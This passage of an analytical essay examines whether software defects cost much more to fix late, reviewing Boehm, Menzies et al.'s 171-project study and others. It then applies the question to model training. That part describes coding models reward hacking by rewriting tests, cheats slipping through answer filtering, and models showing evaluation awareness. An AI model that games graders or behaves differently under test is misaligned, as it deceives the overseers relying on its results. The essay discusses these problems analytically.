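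Only a report from Hughes Aircraft gave Lee enough numbers to attempt a table of his own. The report covered tens of thousands of defects, and his table looked "like a mountain range". In almost every row, a repair during system test took longer than one during maintenance. Even repairs made without delay ranged from 0.36 days during requirements analysis to 2 days during functional test. McConnell's table conceals this difference because it has a 1 in every cell for an immediate repair. If the Hughes figures are typical, a repair during testing can take over five times as long as one during requirements analysis for reasons unrelated to delay.

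Lee had to guess how the report's headings corresponded to those in McConnell's table, and one of the report's printed tables covers parts of two others. He thought these tables compared the stage in which engineers detected a defect with the stage in which they fixed it. Menzies and colleagues read them as comparing the stage in which a defect was introduced with the stage in which it was removed, which is the comparison needed to test the delayed issue effect. They drew much the same conclusion, that costs need not rise exponentially or even steadily.

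### Nine sources with project data

Menzies and colleagues searched the literature more widely, following citations backwards and looking for terms such as "cost to fix". Nearly every citation they found led to Boehm's 1981 book or his related papers. Four popular works that relied on the book, including Pressman's, had over 14,500 citations between them.

They found nine sources that used data from real projects. Four were the studies behind Boehm's curve. A 1995 report on the telecommunications company Nortel found that the cost of fixing software rose exponentially between system test and patching at customers' sites. A 2004 NASA report on five projects produced a curve that matched Boehm's. The other three were the Hughes report, a 2002 study that fitted curves to the cost of one class of error, and a 2007 study of 19 organisations, which confirmed an exponential rise but seems to have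 relied on a survey of opinions.

The Nortel and NASA reports add evidence from outside Boehm's four organisations, and both support a steep rise in the cost of fixing defects late. However, Menzies and colleagues could not get the underlying data, which they describe as a common problem across this literature. They say the same of the studies that found small increases, so the older findings on both sides cannot be checked.

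The NASA report also contains a table of nine earlier "studies" of error costs. Menzies and colleagues looked up where the numbers came from and found that only Boehm's book had real project data behind it. Five of the nine give a figure for every stage:

| Basis of the figures | Requirements | Design | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm's 1981 book, several projects | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| A 2001 source missing from the bibliography | 1 | 3 | 5 | 37 |
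| Extrapolation from defect counts on one project | 1 | 3 | 7 | 51 |
| Invented example | 1 | 20 | 45 | 250 |
| No data given | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The other four are three more invented examples and a pen-and-paper exercise. One row of the table, 1 : 3 : 7 : 51, is Cigital's dollar figures expressed as rounded ratios, and another, 1 : 10 : 100 : 1,000, is the rule of ten. Most of the numbers in the table were made up to illustrate a calculation, though a reader could mistake them for nine teams of researchers agreeing that costs rise steeply.

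Invented examples have entered the literature in other ways too. A reader who replied to Bossavit's note on the dollar figures pointed to a 2002 report by NIST, the American standards institute, which includes a table of made-up repair costs to show how the report would later assign costs to stages. The reader found that an IBM paper had cited these numbers as if they described real projects.

### How widely engineers believe it

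Menzies and colleagues also surveyed professional developers, whom they recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and screened with a test of basic terms. Sixteen developers rated the statement that requirements errors are the most expensive to fix in production and the cheapest to fix early. Their median agreement was 5 out of 5, the highest for any of the survey's 11 statements. Thirty researchers from the programme committees of two software conferences gave a median of 4 both to this statement and to the broader one that errors get more expensive the longer they stay in a system.

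Sixteen developers are too few to represent a profession, and several of the other statements in the researchers' survey had only four to seven ratings to compare with. The surveys also tested a weak version of the claim. Someone who thinks a late repair costs twice as much as an early one could agree with both statements, even though a doubling over a whole project would fail the test for a delayed issue effect. The researchers who disagreed generally wrote that the cost depends on how a team works and how adaptable the system is.

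Teachers have helped sustain the belief. Greg Wilson, co-editor of a book on the evidence behind software practices, writes in his 2021 review of Menzies and colleagues that he taught Boehm's curve for over twenty years before their paper changed his mind. Contrary evidence doesn't always have that effect. Bossavit found that a doctoral thesis by one of Menzies's own students cited the paper for the finding that delayed issues can become harder and costlier to resolve.

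### Unsupported or refuted

Bossavit established that the institute ran courses and that nobody has produced the data behind the notes. The instructors might have copied real figures from an internal report or invented an example for the classroom. Hillel Wayne, who writes about research on software engineering, goes further than this evidence allows in Computer Things' *I ****ing hate Science* (2021), where he says that the IBM study doesn't exist and that its chart is "completely made up", as far as anybody knows.

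The reader with the first edition of Pressman argues that real figures existed. He had worked at the British computer maker ICL, and he says he once had several reports, some from IBM, whose measured defect costs agreed with Pressman's to within an order of magnitude. Bossavit asked to see them and promised to correct his own writing if they held up, but the published exchange ends without the reader producing them. The reader's memory is a reason not to call the numbers fabricated, but nobody else can use it to check them.

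Better evidence for large ratios comes from online workshops that Forrest Shull and others held with industry experts and reported in 2002. Participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on. (Lee gives the larger figure as 135.) Toshiba is not among the companies behind Boehm's curve, so its figure doesn't just repeat his data. But neither company supplied its raw data, and the participants may have known the 100:1 figure and picked projects that fit it.

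The workshop results also suggest why large ratios can be accurate but misleading. According to Lee, the high figures applied to severe defects, and the ratio for less severe ones was about 2:1. Menzies and colleagues cite data from NASA's Johnson Space Center, also reported by Shull, in which certain noncritical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Suppose 100 defects would each cost the same to fix early, but fixing them late costs 117 times as much for 5 severe defects and twice as much for the other 95. The average late repair then costs about 8 times as much as an early one. A manager who applied the factor of 117 to every defect would overestimate the savings from early checks by a factor of about 17.

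Wayne himself thinks the research tentatively supports the idea that late bugs cost more, mainly because the bugs that take longest to fix tend to come from design, such as unexpected interactions between features. This is an argument for careful design, but it compares different kinds of bug, so it doesn't show that any one of them would have been quicker to fix earlier.

Twenty textbooks that repeat one measurement add no new evidence for it. If a number's source can't be traced, there is less reason to believe it, but that doesn't show that the number is wrong or that repair costs are flat. The 100-fold rise might have been accurate for large systems in the 1970s, when programmers worked with punch cards, and it might still hold for some severe defects today. The old sources don't justify applying it to software in general.

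To test the claim properly, researchers need repair times for defects and records of the stages at which each defect was introduced and removed. Few such records are available. In *increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021), Derek Jones, who collects software engineering data, said he knew of only two datasets on the distance between a mistake and its detection, and one of them contained defect counts but no repair times. Menzies and colleagues tested the claim using time logs from 171 projects.

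## What later measurements of software repair found

Menzies and colleagues got their time logs from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, which teaches a project management method called the Team Software Process (TSP). TSP teams plan their work as small tasks, inspect each other's work and record their time with a stopwatch tool. A coach checks the records before sending them to the SEI. By late 2014 the SEI held data from 212 projects. The researchers excluded 41 with too few defects, leaving 171 projects from 45 organisations, mostly in the United States and Mexico. The teams' products included banking systems, consumer applications, engineering design tools and medical devices.

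Unlike Boehm's chart, the TSP records include the stage at which each defect was introduced, so the researchers could compare short and long delays for defects from the same stage.

### How the study timed a repair

In TSP, a defect is any correction that a product needs after someone has finished building it. A typing error counts if a programmer finds it in a later review, but not if she corrects it while writing the code. Many of the defects were therefore small, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation.

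Developers log their time against tasks such as an inspection meeting or a test session, and leave out interruptions. If three people attend a 30-minute review, the log shows 90 minutes. One session often turns up several defects, so the researchers used an average:

time per defect = working time on the task ÷ number of defects found in it

If a 90-minute review finds 6 defects, each counts as 15 minutes. This covers noticing the problem, preparing a fix and checking that it works. The developers also estimated the time for each defect, but Menzies and colleagues preferred the average because the individual estimates leave out time spent on things like meetings and running tests.

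The researchers then grouped the defects by stage introduced and compared the repair times within each group. They used the Scott-Knott procedure, which finds the split that best separates the stages into a faster set and a slower set. A split is accepted only if the difference is statistically reliable, here at 99 percent confidence, and reasonably large. The difference is large enough if a repair picked at random from the slower set takes longer than one from the faster set at least about 60 percent of the time; 50 percent would mean no difference. The two sets get different ranks, and the procedure is repeated on each. If there is no acceptable split, all the stages share one rank.

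### Median times by stage

Menzies and colleagues report these median times, in minutes, for defects introduced in three of the stages. In TSP, a developer does a review alone and a group does an inspection. A dash means the combination is impossible or had fewer than 30 defects.

| Where the team removed the defect | Introduced in requirements | Introduced in design | Introduced in coding |
|---|---|---|---|
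| Requirements review | 13 | – | – |
| Requirements inspection | 12 | – | – |
| Design review | 10 | 11 | – |
| Design inspection | 9 | 8 | – |
| Code review | – | 10 | 10 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 9 | 10 |
| Unit test | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Integration test | 33 | 17 | 14 |
| System test | 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Acceptance test | – | 14 | 16 |

The statistical tests gave all the stages within each column the same rank, and even the rise from 13 to 33 minutes for requirements defects didn't pass them. None of the columns shows a delayed issue effect, which the paper defines as each stage taking longer than all the earlier ones together. For a requirements defect, the six medians before integration test add up to 67 minutes, about twice the 33 minutes a repair took during integration test.

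The procedure ranked only one stage differently, which was unit test for mistakes made in planning. These mistakes took a median of 8 minutes to fix in requirements review, 11 in design inspection and 24 in unit test, which was ranked as slower. This threefold increase technically meets the definition, since 24 is more than 8 + 11. But the stages in between had too few defects to report, and if their medians had added up to just 5 minutes, the condition would have failed.

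The medians still seem to rise modestly in later testing. The paper gives ten medians for integration, system and acceptance testing, including two for defects that were already present before development began. All ten are 10 to 154 percent higher than the median at the first check listed for defects of the same origin.

Repair times rose somewhat more for the slowest repairs. Ninety percent of the requirements defects caught in requirements review took 42 minutes or less to fix. For those caught in system test, the equivalent figure was 126 minutes, three times as long, and about a quarter took at least 108 minutes. No other group of defects had a larger increase at the 90th percentile. Even among these slow repairs, the increase was far smaller than the 40-fold or 100-fold rise on Boehm's charts.

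The paper's text doesn't always match its tables. It describes 13 minutes as 130 percent more than 10, when the increase is 30 percent, and it gives the median project length as 46 days, where the table has 61. It also says the researchers excluded projects with fewer than 30 defects, but in the table a quarter of the remaining projects had 28 or fewer. These errors don't affect the median repair times.

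### The distortion in cost per defect

Dividing the total time for a test phase by the number of defects found can produce a rising curve of time per defect even when repairs aren't getting slower. Suppose a test phase takes 100 hours to prepare and run, whatever it finds, and each repair adds 1 hour. If the phase finds 100 defects, it takes 200 hours, or 2 hours per defect. If it finds 10, it takes 110 hours, or 11 hours per defect. A team that caught 90 of the 100 defects in earlier reviews would look over five times worse on this measure, although its repairs were just as quick and it spent 90 fewer hours on the test phase.

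An article on AgileConnection, a site for software teams, compares two projects. Dan's team spent 40 working days in system test, fixed 125 defects and still had more than 300 left. Avery's team had removed most of its defects beforehand and needed only 20 days. Its average system-test time per defect still looked high, at 8 hours, which the article attributes to how much work the team had done earlier.

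The same thing can happen within one project, because each test leaves fewer defects for the next. Suppose three successive tests each take 20 hours to run and find 80, 16 and 4 defects, and every repair takes 1 hour. The total time per defect is then 1.25, 2.25 and 6 hours. This series meets the criterion for a delayed issue effect, since 6 is more than 1.25 + 2.25, even though repair time stayed the same. This may have distorted some of the steep older figures, but nobody can tell without the companies' raw data.

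Menzies and colleagues accept that their method can exaggerate repair times when a large test suite finds few defects. In the 171 projects, this distortion should mostly have made late repairs look slower than they were. They still found hardly any delayed issue effect, so on this point the bias strengthens their conclusion.

But averaging can also hide a rise in repair time. Reviews take time too, even when they find few defects, and adding the same overhead to an early and a late repair shrinks the ratio between them. If a repair takes 1 minute in review and 10 minutes in test, and 9 minutes of overhead are added to each, the averages are 10 and 19 minutes, so a tenfold increase looks like less than a doubling.

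Dividing a session's time equally among its defects can also hide the occasional one that takes much longer to fix. If a test session turns up a requirements mistake that takes 110 minutes and nine coding slips that take 10 minutes each, each of the ten is recorded as taking 20 minutes. Menzies and colleagues point out that defects with very long fix times, if they were common, would appear among the slowest repairs. That is less reassuring when such a defect shares a session with quick fixes, because averaging lowers its recorded time. An analysis of the developers' individual estimates could show how much this matters, though it would leave out the time spent running the tests.

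### Projects and defects the study missed

The data end at delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the papers reporting the effect also found large increases before delivery, so the effect should have appeared in these data. This is a good argument against Boehm's curve, which rises steeply before release. It doesn't refute the looser claim that costs jump on the day of release, or contradict the high ratios from Toshiba and IBM for repairs after delivery.

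Most of the projects were also small, and Boehm himself expected the cost of fixing a defect to rise only gently in small systems. The median team had 6 people and worked for 61 days. Among the 117 projects that recorded the size of their code, the median was about 4,200 lines and the largest was 88,394. A requirements mistake found in system test on a two-month project may be only a few weeks old, with little code depending on it. Many projects couldn't have such a mistake because they started from requirements that somebody else had written. Of the 148 projects whose first and last stages the paper lists, only 36 ran from requirements to system test.

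All the teams used TSP, and the paper is not entirely consistent about how much that matters. Menzies and colleagues argue that TSP is mainly a better way of recording work and couldn't by itself eliminate a widespread problem. Later they describe it as a mature process built to reduce risk, and they make no claim about projects that don't use it. The paper discloses that two of its four authors worked for the SEI, which developed TSP.

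TSP may partly explain why the repair times are so flat. The teams found and fixed 44 percent of their defects before coding. If early reviews keep later repairs quick, for example by clearing up the misunderstandings that would have spread furthest, then the flat times are a benefit of early intervention. A team that dropped its reviews because late repairs seemed quick might then find those repairs taking longer. The study didn't compare these projects with similar ones that didn't use TSP, so it can't show whether the early reviews had this effect.

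The researchers also didn't separate severe defects from minor ones, though the high ratios from industry experts applied to severe defects. Menzies and colleagues cite research by Harter and others that links a disciplined process to fewer severe defects in large or complex systems, so a sample of disciplined teams may contain few of the defects most likely to become expensive.

Repair times also varied widely. For most combinations of stages, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was larger than the median. With so much variation, a statistical test on few defects can miss a real doubling in repair time, and some combinations may have had as few as 30. The researchers tried to repeat the analysis on subsets of similar projects, but the two largest had only 17 and 12 projects, too few for a reliable answer. The study therefore doesn't show whether, for instance, medical software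 behaves differently from web portals. In his review of Menzies and colleagues, Greg Wilson also wondered how widely the result generalises.

The demanding definition of "very much more" is less of a weakness than it may seem, because the researchers also used the Scott-Knott procedure to look for any clear difference, and they found only one. Checking only whether each stage cost more than all the earlier ones combined could have missed a steady fivefold rise. The study is therefore strong evidence against a steep rise before delivery in small, well-run projects, but weak evidence that late repairs cost exactly the same as early ones.

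### Five possible explanations

Menzies and colleagues offer five hypotheses, still to be tested, for why the effect was missing. It may be a relic of the punch-card era. It may appear only sometimes, since they found nearly as many papers without it as with it. It may be confined to very large systems. Modern methods may have reduced it by encouraging teams to revise old parts of a program, and modern tools may have reduced it by making code easier to reorganise on a large scale.

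The older evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that steeply rising repair costs are a relic of early programming. Boehm's flatter cost curve for small projects dates from 1980, when programming tools were still primitive, while the figures from Toshiba, IBM and NASA showing a steep rise appeared in the 2000s. If age were the main factor, costs should have risen steeply for the small projects of 1980 too, so project size explains these results better.

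If better methods and tools flattened the curve, the same kind of project would have had a steeper curve in 1980 than in 2010. A dataset that covers only 2006 to 2014 can't test this. There is also anecdotal evidence that Extreme Programming, a modern method, doesn't guarantee the low cost of change that it depends on. Menzies and colleagues cite a report by Elssamadisy and Schalliol on a three-year Extreme Programming project with 50 people and 500,000 lines of code, in which rework became more and more expensive as the program grew.

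### Other studies with small or irregular increases

Engineers can evidently keep repair costs down even on a very large program, at least if they plan for it. The million-line system in which design changes took only about twice the effort of later ones was a safety-critical missile defence project that Royce described in 1998. According to Menzies and colleagues, the cost of fixes on that project rose only slowly during coding and testing.

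The increase in repair cost at NASA's Johnson Space Center was only 25 percent, but that figure covers certain noncritical defects, and the rise could be steeper for critical ones.

*Hughes Aircraft's Widespread Deployment of a Continuously Improving Software Process* (Willis, 1998) is the largest of the older sources, with tables covering over 66,000 defects. Hughes had spent 25 years improving its process and was extending it to virtually all of its 5,000 software engineers. The two largest bodies of evidence against a steady, steep rise in repair times, from Hughes and from the TSP teams, therefore both come from organisations that worked unusually hard to catch defects early.

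Derek Jones did find a clear upward trend in a later analysis, *increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*. He plotted repair times for 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project against the number of stages between the mistake and its detection. Repair time rose roughly with the square root of that number, so a defect found after four stages would take twice as long to fix as one found after a single stage, and a defect found after nine stages would take three times as long. The increase slows as the delay grows, whereas an exponential increase would speed up. The curve also fails the test for a delayed issue effect at the third stage, because the relative repair time there (1.7) is less than the sum for the first two stages (1 + 1.4).

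Jones had to simplify by treating all neighbouring stages as equally far apart, but he thinks a more sophisticated model would still show an upward trend. That trend is compatible with the results from the 171 projects, where the medians for late stages also tended to be higher. A small trend may be easier to see in a single project because it avoids the differences between teams that add to the spread in a larger sample.

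He also points out that all such studies depend on which mistakes get recorded. The project was safety-critical, so its developers recorded every mistake they found, including many that took under five minutes to fix. On other projects, programmers would probably have fixed small mistakes without recording them. If most of those unrecorded mistakes are early ones, early repairs look slower on average than they were, and the curve looks flatter.

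*increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* also describes cases where an earlier check could cost more than the later repair, even if repair costs rise with delay. For example, customers may refuse to read a requirements document but be willing to try a working program. Some coding mistakes show up only when programmers combine their work in an integration test.

Basili and Shull (2005), in *Evolving Defect "Folklore"*, compared seven older datasets to test common beliefs about defects, including the belief that a team can safely build something now and fix it later. In one dataset, 68 percent of repairs took less than an hour, and in another, 84 percent took less than a few hours. The paper describes the 68 percent as faults found after delivery and the 84 percent as fixes to a requirements document. Judging by its earlier descriptions of the datasets, however,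 it attaches these figures to the wrong ones, so it is uncertain which figure belongs to the late repairs. Either way, most repairs after delivery took no more than a few hours. The figures don't give a ratio of late to early repair costs, because the two datasets come from different systems, a computer simulator and a flight control program. A small minority of the repairs took exceptionally long, with 1 percent in one of the datasets taking more than a few days.

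Many repairs are quick, possibly because they are confined to a small part of the program. In three of the datasets, engineers fixed between 85 and 94 percent of the defects by changing a single module. In two others, about 40 percent of defects required someone to look at more than one module to understand the fix. If fixing a mistake rarely requires changing later work, the main reason for rising repair costs is usually absent in software, although finding the cause may still take longer as the program grows.

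Basili and Shull also found that during design and code reviews, engineers needed less time to correct something missing than something wrong. But among the defects that customers reported after delivery, the missing things were more expensive to fix. They suggest that an omission caught in development tends to be a small part of the system, while one that a customer notices may be a complex function the customer had assumed would be there. For example, a missing payment system costs more to add than a missing error message. If so, part of the apparent rise in cost after delivery comes from comparing small omissions with large ones.

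### Boehm on architecture and project size

In a 2010 chapter of a book published by O'Reilly, Boehm considered whether Beck's flat curve was realistic. He asked whether Extreme Programming and similar methods could ensure a flat curve, what else might flatten it, and how projects with a steep curve could reduce the number of fixes they need. These questions imply that the slope differs between projects and that engineers can influence it. The chapter came out before the study of the 171 projects, so it can't be a reply to it.

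Menzies and colleagues report that Boehm attributed the low repair costs on Royce's missile defence project to a process that removed the risks in the system's architecture early on. Architecture here means the division of a program into large parts and the rules by which they communicate. A good architecture keeps most repairs local.

Boehm and Basili's *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* describes one architectural mistake in large projects, which is to design for normal operation and make room for unusual conditions only later. This causes major breakage in the architecture, the design and the code. Suppose an airline builds a booking system that assumes its central database is always available. To let travel agents keep working during an outage, each office may need its own copy of the data and a way to settle conflicts when two offices sell the same seat. These changes get harder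 to make as more programs come to rely on the central database.

This explanation accounts for more of the evidence than size alone. Small programs have few parts that can depend on a mistake, so their repair costs stay low with little effort. Large programs can have steep repair costs, but Royce's project avoided them by working on the architecture at the start. The explanation also suits Boehm, because he can count flat cost curves as successes for early work. A fair test would compare large projects that did this early architecture work with similar ones that didn't, and a single missile defence project can't provide that comparison.

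### When a steep rise is credible

Premise 1 is false as a general rule about software, because many repairs cost little more late than early. It remains plausible for some defects, most of all for mistakes in decisions that much of the later work depends on, particularly in large systems. Menzies and colleagues use the example of an aircraft carrier. They accept that delay may still raise the cost of fixing its basic architecture, but say that teams can revise smaller programs, such as radar displays, more freely if the connections between them are well defined. They report no evidence either way for complex architectures, software that has to be highly reliable or badly run projects.

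A steep rise in cost is also plausible after delivery if a defect is severe or the repair is hard to distribute. Menzies and colleagues note that Facebook could send a new version of its whole program to its servers every day in about 30 minutes. But Jones points out in a reply to a reader that the maker of a device without a suitable network connection may have to ask customers to send it back.

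Anyone who claims a steep rise in repair cost should be able to show it for defects of similar kind and severity, with the fixed cost of testing counted separately. Defects whose repair cost rises steeply may be rare and still account for most of the savings from catching defects early. Suppose a project has 1,000 defects. Twenty are architectural mistakes that take 1 hour to fix early and 50 hours to fix late, and the other 980 take 10 minutes early and 15 minutes late. Catching the 20 early saves 980 hours, while catching all the others early saves about 82. The median repair would take 10 minutes if the team found everything early and 15 if it found everything late, so a study of medians would miss nearly all of the savings.

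## What counts as a defect, a stage and a repair in model training

A software defect is usually a piece of text, such as a line of code or a sentence in a specification, and repairing it means changing that text. A language model that cheats on its tasks contains no such line, so anyone comparing the cost of early and late repairs must first decide what the defect is, when it entered the model and what would count as removing it.

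### The grader, the tendency and the exploit

Basili and Shull divide "defects" into errors, faults and failures, using definitions from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. An error is a mistake in somebody's thinking. A fault is the concrete result of that mistake in the software. A failure happens when the running software doesn't behave as its users expect. One error can lead to several faults, several faults can combine to cause one failure, and some faults never cause a failure.

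The terms fit model training if "fault" covers two things:

| Term | Online shop that charges the wrong tax | Coding model that cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A programmer believes that all customers pay the same rate | A developer believes that a passing test means a solved task |
| Fault | The program contains only one rate | The grader accepts rewritten tests, and the model has learned to rewrite them |
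| Failure | A customer abroad pays the wrong amount | The model rewrites a user's test and reports success |

The faulty grader is a tool that developers use to make the model, and it stays with them. The tendency the model learned is stored in its adjustable numbers, called weights, and goes wherever the model goes. Similarly, correcting a misshapen factory mould improves the next casting but does not fix the parts already cast.

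For premise 2, the defect has to be the model's tendency to cheat, because only the tendency can survive from one training stage to the next. Counting visible exploits can miss this tendency. A model can rewrite a test only if it has permission to change the file, and it may do so only when it can't solve the task honestly. Testers who lock the file or set easy puzzles could therefore see no cheating even if the model had learned to cheat.

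### What a repaired grader changes

Suppose a developer discovers the loophole and makes the test file read-only. No later attempt can earn a reward by rewriting the file. But the weights don't change until someone trains the model again, so a customer who gives the model a writable test file may still see the exploit.

Further reinforcement learning with the repaired grader may weaken the tendency, depending on the tasks. Khalifa and colleagues trained their models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method in which the model makes several attempts at the same problem. The training procedure compares each attempt with the others. Leaving out a scaling step, it makes an attempt more or less likely according to

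push = score of the attempt − average score of the group

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a puzzle. One solves it, two cheat by rewriting the test, and five fail honestly. The flawed grader gives 1 point to the solution and to both cheats, so the average is 0.375 and all three get a push of +0.625, their score minus the average. The repaired grader gives a point only to the solution. The average falls to 0.125, the solution gets +0.875, and the cheats and honest failures all get −0.125. Training now discourages cheating on this puzzle, but no more than it discourages an honest failure.

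If the puzzle is too hard for the model, all eight attempts fail under the repaired grader. The average and every push are then 0, so the model learns nothing about cheating from that puzzle. This is a problem because some models cheat when a puzzle is too hard. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that o4-mini, the OpenAI model that wrote their example answers, occasionally did so when it couldn't find a correct solution. Practice on easier puzzles may still reduce cheating on hard ones, since the same weights produce the answers to both, but this isn't guaranteed. A penalty for tampering would help more here. If the two cheats score −1 each and the six honest failures score 0, the average is −0.25, so each cheat gets a push of −0.75 and each honest failure gets +0.25.

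A flawed grader can also do damage before reinforcement learning starts. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 example answers from o4-mini and, following common practice, kept only those that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of the remaining 15,599 were cheats. The filter removed honest failures but kept every successful cheat, because a successful cheat passes the test. Repairing the grader after fine-tuning would have been too late to keep those examples out of the training data.

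### Dating a tendency

A defect counts as introduced in the stage when training puts the tendency into the weights, which may be long after someone wrote the faulty grader that caused it. The same grader can introduce the defect during supervised fine-tuning, by letting bad examples through, or during reinforcement learning, by rewarding the model's own cheating.

Developers have an advantage over most engineers because they can save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and later run the same test on each copy to see when the cheating began. But a clean result from an early checkpoint is not conclusive. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, models hardly cheated right after fine-tuning on the contaminated examples, but several began to cheat during reinforcement learning.

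A developer might also be able to guess which training stage produced an exploit from its form alone. Khalifa and colleagues examined two models. One was first fine-tuned on the contaminated examples, and nearly all of its cheats made the test pass automatically. The other learned to cheat during reinforcement learning alone, and it always changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. The clue is weak, however, because the two models also differed in size, with about 7 billion and 3 billion weights.

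Within a long stage, the amount of training since a tendency appeared is a better measure of delay than the number of stages passed. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 600 steps and a tendency appears at step 100. A team that notices at step 150 can go back to the checkpoint from step 100 and repeat 50 steps, while a team that notices at step 600 has to repeat 500. The second repair takes ten times as much computing, although both teams found the problem in the stage that produced it.

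Developers also have trouble telling when a tendency is gone, because they cannot delete it as a programmer deletes a faulty line of code. They can only measure how often the model still cheats. If a model cheats on 1 percent of tasks, there is about a 5 percent chance that 300 independent trials will show no cheating. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without cheating.

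Even that assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is OpenAI's safety report on the model. OpenAI found more signs of "evaluation awareness" in it than in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that it seemed to recognise when it was being tested. If a model can tell that it is being tested, a low rate of cheating is weaker evidence that a repair worked.

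### Ways to repair a model

A developer who finds the tendency late can train the current model further, for example with a penalty for tampering or with new example answers. This takes little compute if a short round of training is enough, and it keeps the abilities the model gained in later stages. But it may leave some of the tendency behind or damage other abilities.

Another repair is to return to a checkpoint from before the tendency appeared, correct the data or the grader, and repeat the training from there. This takes more computing and discards the original training after that checkpoint, but the resulting model never learns from the faulty material. It could still learn to cheat from another source.

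The most drastic repair is to discard the model and start again from pretraining. Starting over is sometimes worthwhile. Basili and Shull cite a study of NASA software for planning satellites, in which modules reused from earlier work cost more to repair than newly written ones. They conclude that a team may do better to throw away an early prototype than to keep modifying it. A developer might likewise do better to repeat fine-tuning than to keep patching the fine-tuned model, although a finding about software modules is very weak evidence about model weights.

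Developers can also prevent the failure without changing the weights, for instance by locking test files or monitoring the model's actions. OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems in autumn 2026 only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Such measures can prevent harm, but they have to stay in place for as long as the model has the tendency to fail in that way.

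These options are hard to compare because they differ in more than the amount of computing they need. Staff need time to find the cause, prepare new data and test the result. The repaired model may have lost some ability or may still cheat occasionally, and customers may be harmed before or after the repair. Studies of software repair mostly count working time, a measure that would leave out much of this.

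Suppose further training costs 2 units and leaves a tenth of the cheating, while repeating two stages costs 25 units and leaves none. If the unrepaired tendency would do 100 units of harm, the remaining tenth does 10, so further training is better, with a total of 12 units against 25. If the tendency would do 400 units of harm, the total for further training rises to 42, and repeating the stages is better. The two options are equal at 230 units of harm, but a developer who compared only computing costs would choose further training however great the harm.

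### A pipeline that costs 125 units

The cost of repeating stages is the easiest to calculate. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units of computing, supervised fine-tuning 5 and reinforcement learning 20. If developers find bad fine-tuning data right after fine-tuning, they repeat that stage for 5 units. If they find it after reinforcement learning, they have to repeat both stages for 25 units, so the cost-to-fix ratio is 5. A fault in the pretraining data costs 100 units to fix right after pretraining and 125 at the end, a ratio of only 1.25. In general,

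cost-to-fix ratio = 1 + (cost of the later stages ÷ cost of the stage that introduced the fault)

The amount of training that follows the fault therefore limits the ratio. Once the last stage is over, waiting another year doesn't increase the computing needed to repeat the pipeline. The rule of ten has no such limit, because it multiplies the cost again at every stage.

The pretraining fault also fails the test for a delayed issue effect. Repairing it takes 100 units after pretraining, 105 after fine-tuning and 125 after reinforcement learning. The second figure barely passes, but the third is far below 205, the sum of the first two. The fine-tuning fault passes, since 25 is more than 5, but it has only one later stage to test.

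Finding a fault early can save a lot even when the ratio is low. Finding the pretraining fault early saves 25 units, while finding the fine-tuning fault early saves 20, although the fine-tuning ratio is four times as high. Finding either fault before its stage begins saves the most, because no computing has gone into that stage yet. Checking the pretraining data before training would save 125 units compared with a repair at the end.

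The result also depends on how much computing goes into reinforcement learning. Leading developers seldom publish the split between stages, so it is useful to try several values while keeping pretraining at 100 units and fine-tuning at 5:

| Cost of reinforcement learning | Share of all computing | Ratio for a pretraining fault | Ratio for a fine-tuning fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 5 percent | 1.1 | 2 |
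| 20 units | 16 percent | 1.25 | 5 |
| 100 units | 49 percent | 2.05 | 21 |

If developers put more computing into reinforcement learning, a late repair of bad fine-tuning data takes much more computing relative to an early one. For a fault that enters at the start of reinforcement learning, the ratio of late to early repair stays at 1 in this example because no stage follows, but repeating that stage takes 100 units instead of 5.

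Including staff time usually lowers the ratio. If investigating the bad fine-tuning data takes staff time equivalent to 20 units, whether the problem is found early or late, the early repair costs 25 units and the late one 45, so the ratio falls from 5 to 1.8. A wrong diagnosis can raise the ratio. Suppose the team blames the fine-tuning data, repeats two stages for 25 units and then finds that the fault came from pretraining. Repeating the whole pipeline brings the total to 150 units, more than the original training cost. The ceiling applies only if the team identifies the right stage and the first repeat works.

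### Which engineering mechanisms carry over

Repeating stages is like scrapping a finished product because of one faulty part, since the later training is lost too. A factory can sometimes swap the part instead, and programmers can often correct a single module. A model's weights aren't divided into modules like that, so a developer can't find the part that handles test files and replace it. Some developers fine-tune a model by adding a small, separate set of numbers and leaving the original weights fixed. They can easily remove these numbers, but that removes the tendency only if it came from them.

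However, one training run can change a model's behaviour everywhere. A programmer who has typed a tax rate into 40 places has to correct each one, but a developer who trains a model not to rewrite tests doesn't have to correct every case separately, because the change may carry over to tasks that the training never covered. A late repair could therefore take little work even when the tendency affects many tasks.

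Retesting is more important after further training than after a fix to a well-separated program module. When a programmer corrects such a module, there is reason to expect that the rest of the program still works. Further training can change anything the model does, so earlier test results may no longer hold. OpenAI describes using regression tests, which repeat old checks on a new version, to see whether GPT-6 Astra resists the jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) found in earlier rounds. Computers can run most such tests, but long tasks and human review still take time. Early repairs require retesting too, so retesting raises the ratio of late to early repair costs only if the finished model needs more testing than the unfinished one.

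Other people's work may also depend on the faulty model. Khalifa and colleagues warn that cheating in the answers of a "teacher" model can pass to "student" models through fine-tuning, as happened with answers from o4-mini. Repairing the teacher afterwards wouldn't change students already trained on its answers. Their developers would have to repair each one, and the total cost could exceed the ceiling for a single pipeline.

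As with other software, copies in use matter less if the company runs the model on its own servers. If it has published the weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

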